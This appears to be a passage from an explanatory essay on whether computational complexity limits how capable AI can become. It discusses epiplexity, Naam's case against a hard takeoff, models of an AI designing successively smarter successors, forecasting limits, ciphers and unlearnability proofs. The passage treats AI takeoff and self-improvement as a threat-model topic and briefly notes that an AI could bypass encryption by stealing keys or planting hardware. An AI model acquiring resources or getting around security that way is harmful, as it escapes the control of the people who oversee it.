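Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cellular automata of the same kind as Rule 110. They applied each rule 48 times to random starting rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

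| Rule | How a cell changes | Result of training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Quickly learned to predict perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Turns black if either its left neighbour is black, or it or its right neighbour is, but not both | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Changes colour if at least one neighbour is black | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

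After 48 steps of rule 15, the final row is the first row shifted by 48 places, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing useful from it. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model that can't compute all 48 steps can still improve its predictions by learning to recognise these patterns and the results of their collisions.

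All three rules are about equally short and take the same computation to apply. A learner with enough time to apply the rule 48 times could predict all the final rows exactly, and a few lines of code would describe them completely. Finzi and colleagues saw signs of this in another experiment with rule 54, in which a model could write out the intermediate rows before the final one. Above a certain amount of computation, epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had stopped relying on a large collection of patterns and learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

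Chess seems to be like rule 54. AlphaZero uses computation to generate games from the rules, and its networks learn patterns from those games. These patterns partly replace a calculation that would be too long to carry out.

Epiplexity is hard to measure exactly, because nobody can search through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. Their simplest method adds up how far the loss at each point in training lies above its final value, so data that a model keeps learning from for a long time scores highly. This estimate depends on the networks and training settings, and is not guaranteed to be close to the true value. A more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. Finzi and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that for some data epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, but this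 guarantees far less structure than they estimate for real text.

A more basic limit is that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, whether or not it is useful for a particular task. In one experiment, models trained on chess games learned more structure when each record gave the final position before the moves. These models were later better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Stern and colleagues found that cellular automata can also contain a lot of structure without helping a language model much.

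Computation can only reveal consequences of the rules and data it starts from. A simulation of patients might produce patterns doctors have never noticed, but if its designers didn't know that a drug damages the liver, no amount of simulated data would show it.

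## Does computational complexity limit how capable AI can become?

Some writers argue that even very advanced AI will change little, because so many problems are computationally hard. A well-known example is *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), by the science fiction writer Ramez Naam. Naam disputes the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a still smarter one in less time, and so on. Naam argues that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but they still can't solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons.

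Gwern spells out the steps that would lead from observations like this to a general conclusion:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when the instances are small.
3. The most capable agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others do.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
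5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all this is true, no single AI will change much. Gwern accepts the logic but considers every premise questionable or false. Naam didn't take the last two steps of the argument, and thought human-level digital minds would be "a big deal" even without a takeoff.

### Hard classes and useful answers

Planning, theorem proving and training neural networks are NP-hard or harder in general. People often get around this by accepting near-optimal answers or exploiting the structure of typical instances. Gwern adds that they can also change the task. A self-driving car may have worse vision than a person but can measure distances with lasers, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves.

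Gwern also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that mathematicians will always have work because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. In the same passage, Myhrvold cites chess and Go as AI successes, although both are also in hard complexity classes.

Naam's reasonable reply is that an approximate answer may be wrong. The fastest approximate methods in chemistry are also the least accurate, and a drug designer may need more accuracy than they offer. AlphaFold avoided such a calculation, but only because biologists had already collected the data. The claim about hard complexity classes is therefore most convincing for tasks where a nearly right answer is useless.

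More computation can also make much larger cases of some hard problems manageable. Those fast chemistry methods take about n² steps for a system of size n, so a trillion times more computation lets them handle systems a million times as large.

### How far people are from the limit

Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, points out that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computers and plausibly human brains as well, so we can learn nothing from it about how people and machines differ. A machine could outdo people just by having better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, even if it couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

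A growth rate describes how much harder a task becomes as instances get larger, not how two solvers compare on the same instance. Suppose a person can check every combination of ten yes-or-no choices in an afternoon. A machine a billion times faster can check every combination of 40 choices in the same time. The extra speed adds only 30 choices, but no person could check that many combinations in a lifetime.

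The limit would matter more if people were already close to it. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. In chess, however, programs have far surpassed people. Gwern gives Magnus Carlsen's highest rating as about 2882 and that of Komodo, a leading program in 2016, as 3358. Ratings of people and programs come from different lists, but a gap that size would mean that Komodo scored about 94% against the strongest human player in history. No one could have used complexity theory to predict that chess left so much more room for improvement than noughts and crosses.

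### What a small advantage is worth

Small improvements in performance can bring disproportionately large rewards. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are a few per cent of their revenue. A company with a 3% profit margin that cuts its costs by 2% increases its profit by about 65%. Gains can also compound. If two people start with equal wealth and one person's wealth grows 2% a year faster, that person has 2.7 times as much after 50 years.

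In some tasks, however, the rewards level off. If a courier's routes are already within 1% of the shortest possible, even a perfect planner can't save more than 1% of the distance.

Gwern's broadest example is the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have remade much of the planet. The comparison is loose because people also accumulate knowledge over generations, but it shows that diminishing returns to brain size did not prevent large effects.

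AI could have large effects without solving larger problem instances. A champion Go player needs at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy AlphaZero. A million copies of an AI no more capable than an ordinary engineer would change an economy.

### An AI that designs its successor

Naam also applies complexity to AI design itself. If designing an intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design one 40% more intelligent than itself. That AI's successor is only 19% more intelligent, and the gains keep shrinking until the total improvement is a doubling. These figures fit a simple rule, with the original team's intelligence set at 1:

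next AI's intelligence = 2 × √(designer's intelligence)

The team builds an AI of intelligence 2, which builds one of 2.83, which builds one of 3.36. The sequence approaches 4 but never reaches it.

The ceiling depends on assuming that every generation starts the design from scratch with the same time and hardware. If each generation had twice the computing power of the last, intelligence would eventually double every generation, even with n² difficulty. If each generation instead built on its predecessors' design work, intelligence would rise at a constant rate without a ceiling. Gwern objects more generally that an intelligent agent can acquire more resources.

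One of Naam's own examples also conflicts with the ceiling. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This has not led to a takeoff, but Naam notes that each doubling has taken roughly the same time. Such growth is exponential and does not level off at a doubling, though Intel was not limited to a fixed budget.

A 2018 post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes a similar argument from chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If an AI improves at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows roughly as T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. But because Elo is a logarithmic scale, steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. At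 the historical rate of 37.6 points a year, a program is favoured by about 660 to 1 over one from 30 years earlier.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a threshold these returns must exceed for each doubling of software efficiency to come sooner than the last. Below it, each doubling takes longer. In the version of Naam's model where design work accumulates, reaching the threshold requires that doubling the total work at least double intelligence. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence (n²), doubling the work raises intelligence by only 41%, so each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last.

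No theorem gives the real figure. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness is a better basis than "intelligence" for judging what AI can do, because intelligence has no technical definition. The missing definition is also a problem for Naam's model, since a growth rate means little without an instance size, and "twice as intelligent" doesn't describe one.

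### Forecasting chaotic systems

The best support for the complexity argument comes from tasks where more computation really does buy very little. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

d × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

days. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately adds five days, and another tenfold improvement adds only five more. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019, when they estimated from simulations that a tenfold reduction in starting error would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days.

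The true limit is probably stricter. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest scale that instruments can measure extends the forecast by only about 63% as much as the previous halving, so the total gain is finite. Most estimates put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Better instruments and faster computers cannot remove this limit, because it comes from how errors grow in the atmosphere itself.

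The limit applies to predicting the exact course of events. Forecasters can still say that July will be warmer than January, or estimate the chance of a storm. People can also control a system they can't predict. Gwern cites an idea attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict how the bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but can stay upright by correcting each wobble as it happens.

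Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue much more broadly in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as versatile as a person, is mathematically impossible. They reason that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. Part of the difficulty is that these systems are non-ergodic, which means that even a very long record of the past may not represent the future.

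Unpredictable surroundings are a serious problem for a system that only learns from records. But people manage in the same surroundings without an exact model of them, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that machines must do worse. Landgrebe and Smith would also need to explain why people can cope without such a model and machines can't.

### Well-chosen ciphers

A good cipher meets the first three premises almost perfectly. The key's owner picks a hard instance, and a nearly correct key is useless. At 10¹⁸ keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 trillion years. A machine a million times faster would still need about 11 million years, and adding 20 bits to the key would cancel its advantage.

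A cipher called the one-time pad is secure even against unlimited computation. The sender combines each digit of the message with a secret random digit and never reuses those random digits. Every possible message of that length then fits the coded text equally well, so an attacker can't tell which one was sent.

*10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. We have good reason to expect that no AI, however capable, will break a well-designed cipher by trying keys. Except for the one-time pad, this expectation rests on failed attacks rather than proof. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK shows that a cryptographic design experts take seriously can still have a flaw.

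Even a perfect cipher may not protect a secret. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency obtained information by planting hardware in computers on their way to customers, tapping cables and stealing keys. An AI that was good at finding ways around encryption could do great damage without solving a larger instance of the mathematical problem the cipher is based on.

### The claim that human-like behaviour is unlearnable

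*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. It concludes that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that makes errors in exponentially many situations.

In their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, an engineer can collect perfect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, whose behaviour is appropriate with probability at least

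(share of possible behaviours that are appropriate) + ε(n)

where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 1% of possible behaviours suit each situation, and the margin is 1/n². For situations described by 100 binary digits, a program that is right 1.01% of the time passes. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed reliably, since a similarly small chance of finding such a program is enough.

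The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, on the standard assumption that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP.

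Now suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance in three steps:

1. Run the learning method on the labelled examples several times.
2. Test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best one.
3. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly find something better than chance, given enough attempts. If none exists, there is nothing for it to find. The procedure would therefore quickly solve a problem believed to have no fast solution, so if that belief is right, the fast learning method can't exist.

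### Where the examples come from

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that some learning problem is intractable but denies that it is the problem of learning human behaviour. The impossibility proof is about methods that must work on any source of examples that a fast program could generate, whereas an AI developer needs a method that works on examples of what people do.

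The proof does not refer to people, so the same reasoning would show that no practical method can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which only requires comparing their average brightness with a threshold. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring one particular SAT instance intractable because SAT is NP-complete.

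One defence of the theorem is that it understates how hard the real task is, because van Rooij and colleagues gave their imaginary engineer perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by allowing the examples to come from any source, so the result isn't a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

A better defence starts from human versatility. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. For example, someone could encrypt messages with pen and paper, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the results. Human behaviour would then include some cases that can't be learned.

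Guerzhoy doubts that such cases matter much. If the examples include the person's written steps, learning may become much easier, and if the training data include a program for the same procedure, the learner may only need to recognise when to use it. If the examples leave out the key, nobody could expect a learner to succeed. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of an interesting part of human behaviour and a proof that this behaviour is unlearnable. Learning methods also favour some rules over others from the start, and a suitable bias can make a particular task easy even when no method can learn every task.

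This doesn't prove that human-like behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. The criticism appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the original theorem. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy finds that many other doubts about language models also amount to claims about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data.

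The 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy suggests that it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler response is to doubt that producing such beings was intractable, since one success on one planet doesn't show how difficulty grows. The argument also doesn't answer van Rooij and colleagues directly, because evolution didn't work by copying recorded human behaviour.

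### AI proofs of open problems

Mathematics is a good test of the complexity argument. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, and Quanta Magazine (2023) lists automatic theorem proving among the consequences of P = NP. Someone who accepted the first three premises would therefore expect AI to find only proofs slightly longer or harder than those people already find.

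The two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP settled a question that had been open since the late 1970s, and Aaronson reports that both come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Landgrebe and Smith's reason for dismissing many of AI's test results, that the questions may have leaked into the training data, doesn't apply to these proofs because nobody had solved the problem before.

The proofs show that important instances of a problem can still be solved even if the problem is NP-hard in general. This undermines the argument that because theorem proving is in a hard class, AI will not prove the theorems that matter. Myhrvold's reassurance to mathematicians relies on that argument. Human mathematicians had given similar evidence for centuries by proving important theorems, even though the same worst case applies to them.

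These successes don't show that AI can find proofs in general. OpenAI's system solved fewer than a tenth of the open problems it tried. Some of the rest may have no short proof, and others may have one that the system missed. The successes also don't show how the computation needed grows with difficulty, because open problems have no common measure of size. A fair test of the third premise would need many theorems with known shortest proofs, and a record of how much computation it took to find each proof.

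The evidence on rewards is mixed too. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about what computers can't do quickly, so proving it doesn't make any program faster. The attack on HAWK, however, immediately led its designers to withdraw the scheme.

According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), most of the good consequences of P = NP have arrived while ciphers remain unbroken. A fast algorithm for every NP problem would have brought those benefits but also broken the ciphers. AI has delivered the benefits alone because many useful problems contain patterns that a program can exploit, while cryptographers deliberately choose problems that don't.
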